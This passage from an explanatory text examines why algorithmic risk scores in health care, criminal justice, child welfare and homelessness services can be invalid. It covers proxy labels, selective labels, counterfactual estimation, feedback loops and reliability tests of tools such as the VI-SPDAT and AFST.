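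| Label used in training | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did reasonably well on the outcomes that the others were trained to predict. A developer who looked only at overall performance could have defended any of the labels, yet the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. Doctors' discretion made much less difference. Among enrolled patients, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

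The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

The replication makes it unlikely that the result was specific to one hospital. But a count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. If Black patients have less access to care, the count probably understates the gap. The count also does not measure how much a patient would gain from the program. Health systems assume that the sickest patients gain most, and the study did not test that assumption.

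Being in the program can change the label's error rates. Guerdan and colleagues re-analyzed the case and estimated that cost, as a measure of medical need, had a false positive rate of 0.37 and a false negative rate of 0.39 among patients outside the program. Among enrolled patients the rates were 0.64 and 0.13, perhaps because closer supervision leads to more spending on people who are no sicker. By the formula above, if half of each group actually had high needs, the cost label would be positive for about three-quarters of the enrolled patients and half of the others.

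### Arrests as a label for offending

Some researchers accept that re-arrest is a flawed label for reoffending but argue that re-arrest for violent crime is the least biased version of it. Police have less discretion over violent crimes than over drug or traffic offenses, and the racial mix of people arrested for violent crimes roughly matches the mix of offenders that victims report in surveys.

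Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this defense with FBI data on about 3.5 million violent incidents from 2007 to 2016. The incidents came from 16 states, and each involved one offender and one victim whom police had recorded as Black or White. Police made an arrest in 56 percent of the incidents with a White offender and 42 percent of those with a Black offender. The gap was large for robbery (36 and 19 percent) and small for murder (73 and 67 percent) and rape (27 and 25 percent).

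The pattern is the opposite for drug and traffic offenses, where minorities tend to face a higher risk of arrest. Because the direction of the error depends on the crime, an agency cannot assume that arrest data always exaggerate offending by Black people.

Whether an offense leads to an arrest also depends on where it happens. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54 percent led to an arrest, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders but only 5 percent of those with White offenders, so its low arrest rate produced much of the state's racial gap in arrest rates.

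Suppose, for simplicity, that 20 percent of defendants in each city commit exactly one simple assault after release, and police never arrest the wrong person. The recorded re-arrest rate would be 5.2 percent in Memphis and 10.8 percent in Nashville, because a smaller share of assaults leads to an arrest in Memphis. A risk tool trained on both cities would tend to underestimate reoffending among the kinds of people who are more common in Memphis. Fogliato and colleagues expect a similar error for sex offenders, because few rapes lead to an arrest. Past arrests are often among a tool's inputs as well, so the same errors can affect both the inputs and the label.

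Fogliato and colleagues could not determine why the gaps arose. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. In a regression that controlled for the circumstances of each crime, the size and even the direction of the association between race and arrest depended on which incidents were included. They conclude that no single estimate of the "effect" of race is reliable.

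Their data also cannot supply the error rates needed to correct a risk tool. The FBI records only crimes that police know about, and victims reported only about two in five violent victimizations in 2019. The data do not identify wrongful arrests, which would be false positives, or follow offenders over time. Some police agencies may also leave out incidents that did not lead to an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look higher.

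### When an agency has several aims

A label can be free of error and still cover only one of an agency's aims. Economists and computer scientists call the result *omitted payoff bias*. Coston and colleagues give the example of a hotline that wants to reduce both immediate danger and long-term neglect. Suppose one child has an 8 percent chance of serious injury and a 10 percent chance of chronic neglect, and a second has a 4 percent chance of injury and a 50 percent chance of neglect. A model that accurately predicts injury will rank the first child higher, but a county that cares about both outcomes might reasonably send an investigator to the second.

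The aims can also conflict. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to weigh the risk of a new crime against the defendant's liberty, and a better forecast of crime does not help the judge decide how much that liberty is worth. Some programs do not state their aims clearly. A single label could not represent all the aims behind housing voucher priorities, for example. Research cited by Liu and colleagues found that the priority categories reflected a loose mix of ideas about who deserves help, ties to the local community, and health needs.

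The cost label in the health care case was partly defensible because the programs aim to save money as well as improve care. The manufacturer's revised index served both aims, but someone has to decide how much weight to give predicted cost relative to chronic illness, and patient data cannot determine that.

### Inputs with no link to the outcome

Comparing Y with Y\* also affects which inputs make sense. Coston and colleagues argue that a feature undermines validity if no plausible causal path connects it to the outcome, because any correlation in the training data is then spurious and may disappear elsewhere. Their example is using facial images to predict criminality.

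The causal path between an input and the intended outcome need not be direct. Race is a well-established risk factor for death from COVID-19, and one plausible explanation is that race affects access to health care, which affects survival. Causation can also run from the condition to the input, as when an undiagnosed disease leads to entries in a patient's medical history. But developers have to look for a path to the intended outcome, not just to the label. In the clinic example, the type of clinic affected whether officials noticed harm and removed a child, so it had a clear causal link to removal but no link to harm.

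### Remedies and their assumptions

The best remedy is a better label, but many agencies do not have one. They can instead compare several imperfect proxies. Guerdan and colleagues recommend training a model on one proxy and testing it on others, as the AFST's developers did when they compared its scores with hospital injuries. The comparison is informative only if the proxies are inaccurate for different reasons. Removals and substantiated allegations both depend on an investigation, so a model that predicts both may have learned mainly whom the county investigates.

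*Latent class analysis* uses agreement among several proxies to estimate the error rates of each. It assumes that the proxies are independent once the true outcome is known. Among harmed children, for example, those removed by a judge must be no more likely than the others to have a hospital record of injury. The assumption fails if hospital staff report injured children to the hotline. When proxies share mistakes, the method underestimates their error rates because it counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

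An agency that cannot estimate the error rates can ask how large they would have to be to change its conclusions. This is *sensitivity analysis*. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the true rate for any assumed a and b:

P(Y\*=1) = [P(Y=1) − a] / (1 − a − b)

A county that applies group A's error rates (a = 0.01, b = 0.5) to everyone will estimate, from the recorded rates of 5.9 and 11.5 percent, true rates of 10 percent in group A and 21 percent in group B. If b stays at 0.5 in both groups, these estimates become equal only when group B's false positive rate reaches about 7.2 percent. A difference in missed cases alone could not explain the gap in recorded rates, because with a at 0.01 and a true rate of 10 percent, group B's recorded rate could not exceed 10.9 percent even if officials found every harmed child. The county should therefore look for false positives in group B's records.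 These conclusions depend on the range of error rates the county considers plausible and on its estimate for group A.

If developers know the error rates, they can correct for them while training the model. The method replaces the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, called the *loss*, with a surrogate. Let ℓ₁ be the loss from a prediction if the child suffers harm, and ℓ₀ the loss from the same prediction if the child does not. The surrogate losses are

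- for a positive label: [(1 − a) ℓ₁ − b ℓ₀] / (1 − a − b)
- for a negative label: [(1 − b) ℓ₀ − a ℓ₁] / (1 − a − b)

The surrogate loss averages ℓ₁ for harmed children and ℓ₀ for unharmed ones, so training on the faulty labels has the same expected loss as training on the true outcomes. With group A's error rates, the surrogate for a positive label is about 2.02ℓ₁ − 1.02ℓ₀. Each recorded case of harm counts roughly double because half of all cases go unrecorded.

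The correction requires a + b to be less than 1 and the error rates to be the same for everyone developers apply it to. A county that used group A's rates for group B would still overestimate group B's risk by a factor of two. Guerdan and colleagues extend the method to error rates that differ by decision. In their experiments, which drew on randomized trials in health care and employment, models that corrected only for label error or only for the effects of decisions remained quite unreliable. Their extension assumes, among other things, that developers have recorded everything that affects both the decision and the outcome.

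When nobody knows the error rates, developers can estimate them from "anchors", cases where they know something about the true risk. If they are confident that a certain kind of child faces almost no risk, the share of positive labels among such children is an estimate of a. If they are confident that another kind is almost certain to suffer harm, the share of negative labels among those children is an estimate of b. These estimates depend on the developers being right about the risk, and a county may have little reason to think that its errors in such extreme cases are typical.

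New data can replace some of these assumptions. Researchers can ask people directly about crimes they have committed or suffered, or have clinicians assess a sample of families regardless of what the hotline decided. The new measure has to be more accurate than the label, and the sample has to resemble the people the agency scores. Fogliato and colleagues note that surveys of self-reported offending have mostly covered young people in particular places. One long-running study followed adolescents in Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona, and its findings may not apply to older defendants or other cities.

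## When outcomes are recorded only for some people or some decisions

Even if a county's label contains no errors, selective labels and intervention effects can lead a model trained on it to rank families in the wrong order.

### Missing outcomes

Removal from home is a selective label because it can happen only after a worker has screened in a report. Similarly, banks learn who defaults only among people they lend to, and courts learn who misses a hearing only among defendants judges release.

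Medical researchers have long studied a similar problem called *verification bias*. They can check a diagnosis only in patients who had a definitive test, and doctors choose whom to test partly by how ill they seem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines models that predict acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and related conditions) from electrocardiograms. It cites earlier evidence that testing a model only on patients with recorded diagnoses can substantially distort estimates of its performance.

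Suppose a bank receives 1,000 similar applications and lends to 400 of the applicants, and 20 of those borrowers default, a rate of 5 percent. If the bank had lent to everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2 percent (if none of the other 600 defaulted) to 62 percent (if all of them did). The bank cannot assume it would have been 5 percent, because its loan officers may have rejected people for good reasons that they never recorded.

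### Outcomes that past decisions changed

Some labels can be recorded for everyone. For example, a county can record a new hotline call about a family whether or not it investigated the first call. But an investigation may have changed what happened to the family, so the records mix outcomes for families that were investigated with outcomes for families that were not.

For a yes-or-no outcome, E[Y|X] is the share of people with inputs X who had the outcome under the decisions that workers made. A hotline worker needs E[Y(0)|X], the share who would have had the outcome if the county had investigated none of them. This share is *counterfactual* because the county did investigate some of them.

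In the following invented example, there are 1,000 high-need and 1,000 lower-need families. Within each group, workers choose at random whom to investigate.

| | High-need families | Lower-need families |
|---|---|---|
| Share investigated | 80% | 10% |
| Adverse outcome if investigated | 10% | 20% |
| Adverse outcome if not investigated | 50% | 25% |
| Adverse outcome in the records | 18% | 24.5% |

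The recorded rate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 percent for high-need families and 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 25 = 24.5 percent for lower-need families. A model trained on these records will therefore rank lower-need families as riskier, although high-need families face twice the risk without an investigation. High-need families have the lower recorded rate because most of them were investigated, and an investigation cuts their risk from 50 to 10 percent.

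Following this ranking would increase adverse outcomes. The county currently conducts 900 investigations, and 425 families have adverse outcomes. If it hired enough staff for 1,000 investigations and followed the model, it would investigate only lower-need families, and 700 families would have adverse outcomes. If it investigated only high-need families instead, the number would be 350.

### Estimating risk without an investigation

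Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, show how to estimate E[Y(0)|X] from past records. They make three assumptions:

- *Consistency*: a family's recorded outcome is the one that follows from the decision it received, and investigating one family does not affect another's outcome.
- *No unmeasured confounding*: X includes everything that affected both the worker's decision and Y(0). Among families with the same X, those the county investigated would have done as well or badly without an investigation, on average, as those it did not.
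- *Overlap*: every family had some chance of not being investigated. An agency can leave out cases that workers were certain to investigate, since nobody needs a score for them.

Under these assumptions,

E[Y(0)|X] = E[Y(0)|X, D=0] = E[Y|X, D=0].

The first step assumes no unmeasured confounding, and the second assumes consistency. Overlap ensures that there are families with D=0 to learn from. Developers can therefore train a model on the families that workers screened out and apply it to everyone. In the example, this gives the correct risks of 50 and 25 percent.

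Testing the model is harder. Developers commonly compare scores with all recorded outcomes, or only with those of screened-out families. The table shows the share of adverse outcomes that each of two simple models would catch in the example, as measured by each of these tests and against the true Y(0).

| Outcomes used in the test | Model that flags high-need families | Model that flags lower-need families |
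|---|---|---|
| All recorded outcomes | 42% (180 of 425) | 58% (245 of 425) |
| Screened-out families only | 31% (100 of 325) | 69% (225 of 325) |
| Y(0) for every family | 67% (500 of 750) | 33% (250 of 750) |

The wrong model scores better on both common tests. The second test does even worse than the first because few high-need families are among those the county screened out.

Nobody observes Y(0) for the families the county investigated, so Coston and colleagues use a *doubly robust* estimate. It combines a model ŝ₀(X), which predicts the outcome without an investigation, with a model π̂(X), which predicts the chance that a worker investigates. The estimate for each family is

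ŝ₀(X) + [(1 − D) / (1 − π̂(X))] × [Y − ŝ₀(X)].

If the county investigated the family, D is 1 and only the prediction remains. If it did not, the second term adds the prediction's error, weighted so that the family also represents similar families that the county investigated. Averaging over all families gives the overall risk. To estimate the share of adverse outcomes that a model would catch, developers add up the estimates for the families it flags and divide by the total for all families.

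Suppose ŝ₀ wrongly predicts a 40 percent risk for the 1,000 high-need families. Of the 200 that workers screened out, 100 had adverse outcomes, 20 more than predicted. Because a fifth of high-need families were screened out, each error counts five times. This adds 100 cases, or 10 percentage points, and corrects the estimate to 50 percent. If instead ŝ₀ is right and π̂ is wrong, the prediction errors cancel out and the estimate is still 50 percent. The method needs only one of the two models to be right, but it cannot correct for an unrecorded confounder.

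### Results from Allegheny County

Coston and colleagues applied the method to more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's hotline. Each call had over 1,000 variables, including the type of allegation and the workers' own ratings of risk and danger. The label was whether another call about the family came within six months. Coston and colleagues could not use removal from home because it is a selective label.

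They trained one model on all recorded outcomes and another only on those from screened-out calls. The first looked better when they tested both against all recorded outcomes, and the two looked equally good on screened-out calls. The second model did better on the doubly robust test, both at ranking families and in the accuracy of its probabilities. The first model underestimated risk, especially for families the county had investigated.

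The doubly robust test depends on the same assumptions as the second model, so Coston and colleagues also compared the scores with social workers' later decisions. They expected the highest scores among children whom officials eventually placed outside the home, and the lowest among screened-out cases. The second model's scores followed this pattern, but the first model gave high scores to a larger share of screened-out cases than of any other group. At the county's screen-in rate at the time, half of all calls, the second model would identify 73 percent of the cases that led to placement and the first only slightly more than half. The second model predicted placement with an AUC of 0.62, while the first had an AUC of 0.48, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

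These results are good evidence that ignoring past investigations can ruin a model, but weaker evidence that the second model predicts harm. An AUC of 0.62 is low, repeat calls are a noisy proxy for harm, and placement reflects the judgment of officials who may have used some of the same information as the model.

Past decisions can also distort fairness checks. Coston and colleagues imagine a school that tutors only boys, because the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, and every tutored student passes. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will appear to raise false alarms about boys, and adjusting the model to correct this can make it unfair. In simulated data, people who would have had an adverse outcome without help had an average score of 0.50 in each of two groups. After a standard adjustment to equalize error rates on recorded outcomes, the averages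 fell to 0.42 in the group that had received more help and 0.36 in the group that had received less, which made it harder for the second group to get help.

### Information that the score cannot use

Sometimes an agency has recorded a confounder but cannot use it in a score. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) gives the example of what a caller says to the hotline. The county records the call, but its software could not analyze speech quickly enough to inform the worker's decision. Race is another example, since it may have influenced past decisions but might not be allowed as an input.

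Developers often drop such information, Z, before training. Suppose 1,000 families have identical county records, but the calls about half of them are alarming. Without an investigation, the risk of an adverse outcome is 60 percent for families with alarming calls and 20 percent for the rest. Workers screen out 50 of the families with alarming calls and 450 of the rest. Adverse outcomes follow for 30 of the 50 and 90 of the 450, or 24 percent of the 500 screened out. A model trained on the screened-out families' county records will therefore predict a risk of 24 percent, although the average risk without an investigation is 40 percent across all 1,000 families.

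The remedy is to train in two stages. Developers first train a model on the screened-out families to predict the outcome from both X and Z. They then apply this model to all families and train a second model to reproduce its predictions from X alone. In the example, the first stage gives 60 and 20 percent, and the second averages them to 40 percent. The preferred version adds the doubly robust correction between the stages. Workers can then use the score without Z, although developers still need Z in the training data.

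### Bounds when nobody recorded a confounder

If a worker acted on something that nobody wrote down, developers can still calculate a range for the risk. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, provide a general method. For a hotline, let μ(x) be the rate of adverse outcomes among screened-out families with inputs x, and π(x) the share of such families that the county investigated. Let δ(x) be the amount by which the investigated families' risk without an investigation would have exceeded μ(x). Then

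E[Y(0)|X=x] = μ(x) + π(x) δ(x).

The records contain μ and π but not δ, so developers have to choose a plausible range for δ. Assuming no unmeasured confounding means setting δ to zero.

With no assumption about δ, the risk could be anywhere from 10 to 90 percent for the high-need families in the earlier example, and from 22.5 to 32.5 percent for lower-need families. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the records alone which group is riskier. Now suppose that investigated families would have had between 1 and 1.5 times the risk of screened-out families with the same inputs, which is plausible if workers tend to notice danger. The ranges then shrink to 50–70 percent for high-need families and 25–26.25 percent for lower-need families, so high-need families have the higher risk.

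Random assignment can also narrow the range. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random, and one lenient judge releases 90 of every 100. If 18 of the 90 miss a hearing, between 18 and 28 of the 100 would have missed one if the judge had released everyone. Because assignment was random, the same range applies to stricter judges' defendants, apart from sampling error. An agency can also use a proxy that it records for everyone, such as default on a credit card in place of default on a loan, if the proxy is equally accurate for people with and without a recorded outcome.

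Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third led to a loan, and 2 percent of these loans defaulted within five months. Assuming no unmeasured confounding, a simple credit score had an AUC of 0.637. If unfunded applicants could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default as similar funded ones, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705. If the bank lent only to the safest third of applicants, switching to a score that allowed for up to twice the default risk among unfunded applicants would change the decision on 10.1 percent of applications.

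Newer methods still rely on such assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives bounds for cases where a judge knows more than the algorithm. It obtains exact estimates only by assuming overlap and assuming that, among cases with the same recorded information, whether an outcome is missing does not depend on what it would have been.

When overlap fails, there are no comparable cases with recorded outcomes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using expert agreement to fill in some of the missing outcomes. If almost all hotline workers would screen out a certain kind of call, developers can treat that consensus as information about the outcome. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) develops the idea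 for child welfare. However, experts can be consistently wrong, and the model will then learn their shared mistake.

In some settings, collecting more data cannot reveal the outcome. If doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest, nobody can observe whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgments of what would have happened to such patients. It argues that statistical corrections do not by themselves provide true outcomes to test a model against. Expert judgments do not either, but they are a separate source of evidence.

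### From the recorded cases to the people scored

A result has external validity if it holds for the people an agency scores, in the places and at the times the agency uses the system. Selective labels threaten external validity because the people with recorded outcomes may differ from the full group the agency scores.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, studied the New York City police's stop-and-frisk program. They trained a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon on someone officers suspected of carrying one. They then adjusted the model so that, among people the police had stopped, it would target 11 percent of innocent people in every racial group. They reweighted the data to match the population of each precinct by race, and estimated that citywide the model would target 11 percent of innocent people who were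 white, 14 percent of those who were Black, 15 percent of those who were Black Hispanic and 20 percent of those who were white Hispanic.

The exact figures depend on a doubtful assumption. Kallus and Zhou assumed that, within a precinct and racial group, the people police did not stop resemble those they did, including in the officers' reasons for suspicion. But police presumably stop people who look more suspicious than others. The study still establishes that a model can have equal error rates in its data and unequal ones in the population.

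Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, found a similar problem with loans. They used 7,414 applications from new customers of Commonwealth Bank, 44.9 percent of which led to a loan, and simulated lending decisions and defaults so they knew the outcome for every applicant. They then measured the gap in average predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and other applicants. Testing only on funded applicants understated this gap for every method they tried, and overstated the AUC of models trained only on funded applicants. Estimating the missing outcomes from the application data worked better, but the simulation contained no unmeasured confounding, so the method may do worse in practice.

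A model can also fail when it is used in a new place. Liu and colleagues cite outside tests of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals use to detect sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients.

A change in the law can have the same effect without any move. In their paper on validity, Coston and colleagues imagine a county with data on hotline reports from 2015 to 2020. In mid-2019, the state starts requiring teachers and sports coaches to report suspected abuse. The county then gets more calls, including some that nobody would have made before. If the new law changes only the mix of families, developers can give more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. But the same family record may now indicate a different level of danger, because it takes less to prompt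 a call. Reweighting past cases cannot correct for that, so the county needs outcomes from after the change.

### Labels that a deployed tool changes

Once an agency uses a score, the score affects the decisions that produce the next set of labels. Coston and colleagues list such feedback loops among the threats to a tool's stability over time. Researchers use the term *performative prediction* for settings where a prediction influences the outcome.

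When investigations prevent harm, retraining a model on the resulting records can reverse its ranking of families even though their needs haven't changed. Suppose the county in the earlier example follows the flawed model and investigates only lower-need families. The new records will show adverse outcomes for 20 percent of lower-need families and 50 percent of high-need families, so a model retrained on them will correctly rank high-need families first. If the county then investigates only high-need families, the recorded rates will become 25 percent for lower-need families and 10 percent for high-need families, and the next model will reverse the ranking again.

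When outcomes are missing, feedback can make a model's mistakes permanent. If a county investigates only high-scoring families, it will remove children only from those families. If developers then treat every family without a removal as safe, the next model will score low-scoring families even lower. Policing has a similar problem, since police mostly record crimes where they patrol. Kallus and Zhou cite research that found that in Oakland, California, an algorithm trained on police records would perpetuate unequal drug enforcement.

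Counterfactual training would prevent the reversals only while overlap lasts. A county that investigates every high-need family will have no new data on what happens to such families without an investigation. Workers who sometimes override the score preserve some overlap, but the county must record their reasons, or the overrides will introduce unmeasured confounding. Randomizing some borderline decisions would avoid that problem, if the county could justify it to the families.

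## Whether scores are repeatable and agree with other evidence

An agency can score the same people again to see whether the results repeat. It can also compare the scores with evidence not used to produce them.

### Measuring reliability

Coston and colleagues list four kinds of reliability:

- *Test-retest reliability* is agreement between a person's scores on different occasions.
- *Inter-rater reliability* is agreement between different workers who assess the same case. It can also be low when workers interpret a model's score differently.
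- *Inter-method reliability* is agreement between different instruments, such as two models that developers trained separately to predict loan default.
- *Internal consistency* is agreement among the parts of one test. A predictive model may lack it if it gives very different predictions for similar inputs.

When a test sorts people into categories, researchers often measure agreement with *Cohen's kappa*. If p_o is the share of cases on which two workers agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

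κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Suppose two workers interview the same 100 homeless people and each recommends 20 for supportive housing, but only 10 people are on both lists. The workers agree on 80 people, the 10 they both recommend and the 70 neither recommends. They would agree on 68 by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. Despite the 80 percent agreement, half of the people each worker recommends would not be recommended by the other.

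For numerical scores, an ordinary correlation can hide a problem. If one worker always gives three points more than another, their scores correlate perfectly. Researchers can avoid this with an *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which in its simplest form is

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance among one person's repeated scores).

If people's average scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and each person's repeated scores have a standard deviation of 2, the ICC is 9 / 13, or 0.69. If the cutoff is 8 and errors follow a bell curve, a person whose scores average 9 would still fall short in about 23 percent of interviews.

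The usual measure of internal consistency is *Cronbach's alpha*. For k questions with equal variances and an average correlation of r,

α = k r / [1 + (k − 1) r].

Ten questions with an average correlation of 0.2 give an alpha of 0.71, and forty such questions give 0.91. A long questionnaire can therefore have a high alpha even if its questions are only weakly correlated.

In classical test theory, a score's correlation with any other measure cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a score with a reliability of 0.69 can have a correlation of at most 0.83. But repeating a measurement reveals only the errors that change from one measurement to the next. For example, a person who hides an addiction from every interviewer will get a score that is too low every time.

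### A questionnaire for allocating housing

The VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool) is a short interview that many US communities have used to decide which homeless people to house first. It combines a street-outreach survey of medical vulnerability with a longer assessment, the SPDAT, according to Community Solutions and OrgCode Consulting's *VI-SPDAT Manual* (2014). The score is a sum of points and does not come from a trained model.

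The tool spread because the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) began requiring communities that receive its funds to standardize assessments and prioritize the most vulnerable people. By 2015, more than a quarter of the roughly 400 local planning groups for homeless services reported using it, according to USC's *CESTTRR Final Report 2023*.

Scores on the second version of the VI-SPDAT for single adults run from 0 to 17. Salim (2021) reports in *Examining the Reliability and Validity of the Second Version* that the developers recommend no housing program for people who score 0 to 3. They recommend assessing people who score 4 to 7 for rapid re-housing, which pays rent for up to two years, and those who score 8 or more for permanent supportive housing, a long-term subsidy with support services. OrgCode's chief executive, Iain De Jong, has stressed that the VI-SPDAT is a "triage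 tool" to decide who needs the full SPDAT, but many communities used it to allocate housing.

They did so before anyone had tested it thoroughly. HUD (2015) describes a panel of experts that met in November 2014 to consider the evidence for such tools and judged it to be limited.

*Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)* (Brown and colleagues, 2018) was the first peer-reviewed test of the tool. The researchers obtained records on 1,495 people who had taken the first version between 2014 and 2016, and used subsamples for the individual checks. Their own summary, *New Research on the Reliability and Validity of the VI-SPDAT* (Homeless Hub, 2018), reports that 89 percent of people who took it twice had a different score the second time. Salim instead links the 89 percent to four items in which interviewers rated how impaired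 a person seemed. The second version dropped those items.

If the figure refers to total scores, it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it counts a change of a single point. On the invented test above, with an ICC of 0.69, about 86 percent of people would get a different score the second time. The share of people who crossed a cutoff would be more informative, since crossing a cutoff changes the housing they are offered. Some changes may also be real, because the interviews were up to three months apart. Brown and colleagues suggested other explanations, including poor training, people's reluctance to disclose illegal activity, and staff who altered scores to help clients get housing.

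A later Utah study, described in NLIHC's *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools (SPDATs)* (2025), measured reliability in more detail. It used records from 2014 to 2022 for 7,169 people who had taken the VI-SPDAT and 4,526 who had taken the full SPDAT. Internal consistency was poor for the VI-SPDAT and good for the full SPDAT. With either tool, repeat scores agreed more closely when the same worker did both interviews, and agreement fell most when the interviews were six months to a year apart.

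When the same worker interviews a person twice, the scores may agree because the worker remembers the first interview or holds the same mistaken impression at both, so agreement does not necessarily indicate accuracy. Poor internal consistency is less damaging for this kind of tool than for a test of anxiety, because homelessness workers use it to add up separate hardships, and a person with heart disease need not also have legal problems or few friends. Low consistency is still evidence against treating the total as a measure of one underlying trait called vulnerability.

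### Vulnerability and returns to homelessness

The evidence on validity is mixed. Brown and colleagues found that some questions had little relation to vulnerability and that others had the opposite relation to the one expected, with a health condition linked to lower vulnerability. Among people who found permanent housing, total scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services. The type of housing they received was a better predictor.

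This last result is hard to interpret because communities give more help to people with higher scores, which can hide the risk they would have faced without it. The comparison has to be among people in the same type of housing. Petry, Hill and colleagues, in *Associations Between the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool*, made this comparison for single adults using records from 2015 to 2018, though they do not consider it a formal test of validity. According to HUD's summary of their findings, returns to homelessness rose with the score regardless of housing type, and people who scored 8 or more but went into rapid re-housing returned at three times the rate of those who went into supportive housing.

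These results favor the tool, but returning to services is only one meaning of vulnerability, and it misses people who die on the street. According to Homeless Hub (2021), OrgCode drew heavily on studies of deaths in one northeastern city, mostly among men. A tool built from causes of death could predict who is likely to die well but predict poorly who is likely to lose an apartment.

Other checks compared people's answers with outside evidence. Salim describes a dissertation in which Benjamin King matched interviews from Travis County, Texas, with medical records. People often failed to report medical conditions and rarely reported ones they did not have. King also found that the questions measured vulnerability differently across racial, ethnic and gender groups. In Salim's own study of chronically homeless people in Charlotte, North Carolina, the second version was best at capturing mental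 health problems, but its agreement with other measures was limited.

### Race and the VI-SPDAT

C4 Innovations' *CES Racial Equity Analysis 2019* (2019) examined whether assessments such as the VI-SPDAT perpetuate racial inequity in four local homelessness systems in Oregon, Virginia and Washington State. It found that people of color had lower VI-SPDAT scores than White people and received priority for supportive housing less often.

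Homeless Black people may have a lower average score because the questionnaire is biased or because their average medical vulnerability is lower. The second explanation could be true if discrimination and poverty push Black people into homelessness while they are in better health than homeless White people. Deciding between the two requires an outcome measured outside the interview.

*Chronically Inaccurate?* (Rehn, 2026) examines the SPDAT tools using 57,767 records from Utah. Rehn first looked for *differential item functioning*, in which people with the same level of a trait score differently on a question depending on their group. Across the tools, people of color, men, older adults and veterans scored lower than White people, women, younger adults and non-veterans. Rehn then tracked returns to shelter and found that people who received no housing voucher returned after a median of 28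 days, compared with 841 days for people in rapid re-housing and 1,522 for those in supportive housing. Among people without housing, people of color had one of the highest return rates despite their lower scores.

Returns among people who received no voucher are a reasonable but imperfect approximation of Y(0), because communities did not choose at random whom to leave without a voucher. A high return rate may also reflect discrimination by landlords, which the interview was not designed to measure. But if the score is meant to find people who will stay homeless without help, leaving out the risk of discrimination is a defect.

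Many communities have since stopped using the VI-SPDAT, though NLIHC still described it in 2025 as the first step in many local systems. HUD continued to require a standard assessment, so communities have turned to other tools. One alternative, the DESC Vulnerability Assessment Tool, had already been tested for reliability and validity at the University of Washington. The Utah researchers consider the full SPDAT more reliable than the short form, but still imperfect.

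### Child welfare scores and hospital injuries

In a 2020 paper in *JAMA Pediatrics*, Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues compared children's AFST scores for removal from home, taken at the time of a referral, with whether they later went to an emergency department or were admitted to a hospital with an injury. Coston and colleagues report that high scores also identified children with a higher risk of these visits. Vaithianathan and colleagues concluded that foster care placement is "a reasonable proxy for child harm" and a credible outcome for training such models.

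The result is evidence against the worst possibility, that the score predicts officials' behavior but is unrelated to danger, because doctors who treat a broken arm are not deciding whether to remove a child.

But hospital visits are also an imperfect measure of harm. Many injuries are accidents, and much neglect never causes an injury. Some families go to an emergency department for injuries that others take to a private doctor. If those families have more county records, their scores and their recorded injuries will both be higher even if their children are equally safe. Researchers can test for this by comparing the scores with hospital visits for illnesses that maltreatment does not cause. A strong association would suggest that the score partly reflects how families use hospitals.

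Investigations can also distort the comparison. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, object that the agency would probably intervene once it considered a family high-risk. The score would look less accurate than it is if services prevented injuries, and more accurate if a caseworker or foster parent was quick to take a child to the hospital.

A correlation between scores and injuries also does not show that errors are equal across groups. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 children in each of two groups.

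| | Group A injured | Group B injured | All injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 40 of 200 (20%) | 32 of 400 (8%) | 72 of 600 (12%) |
| Low score | 72 of 800 (9%) | 12 of 600 (2%) | 84 of 1,400 (6%) |

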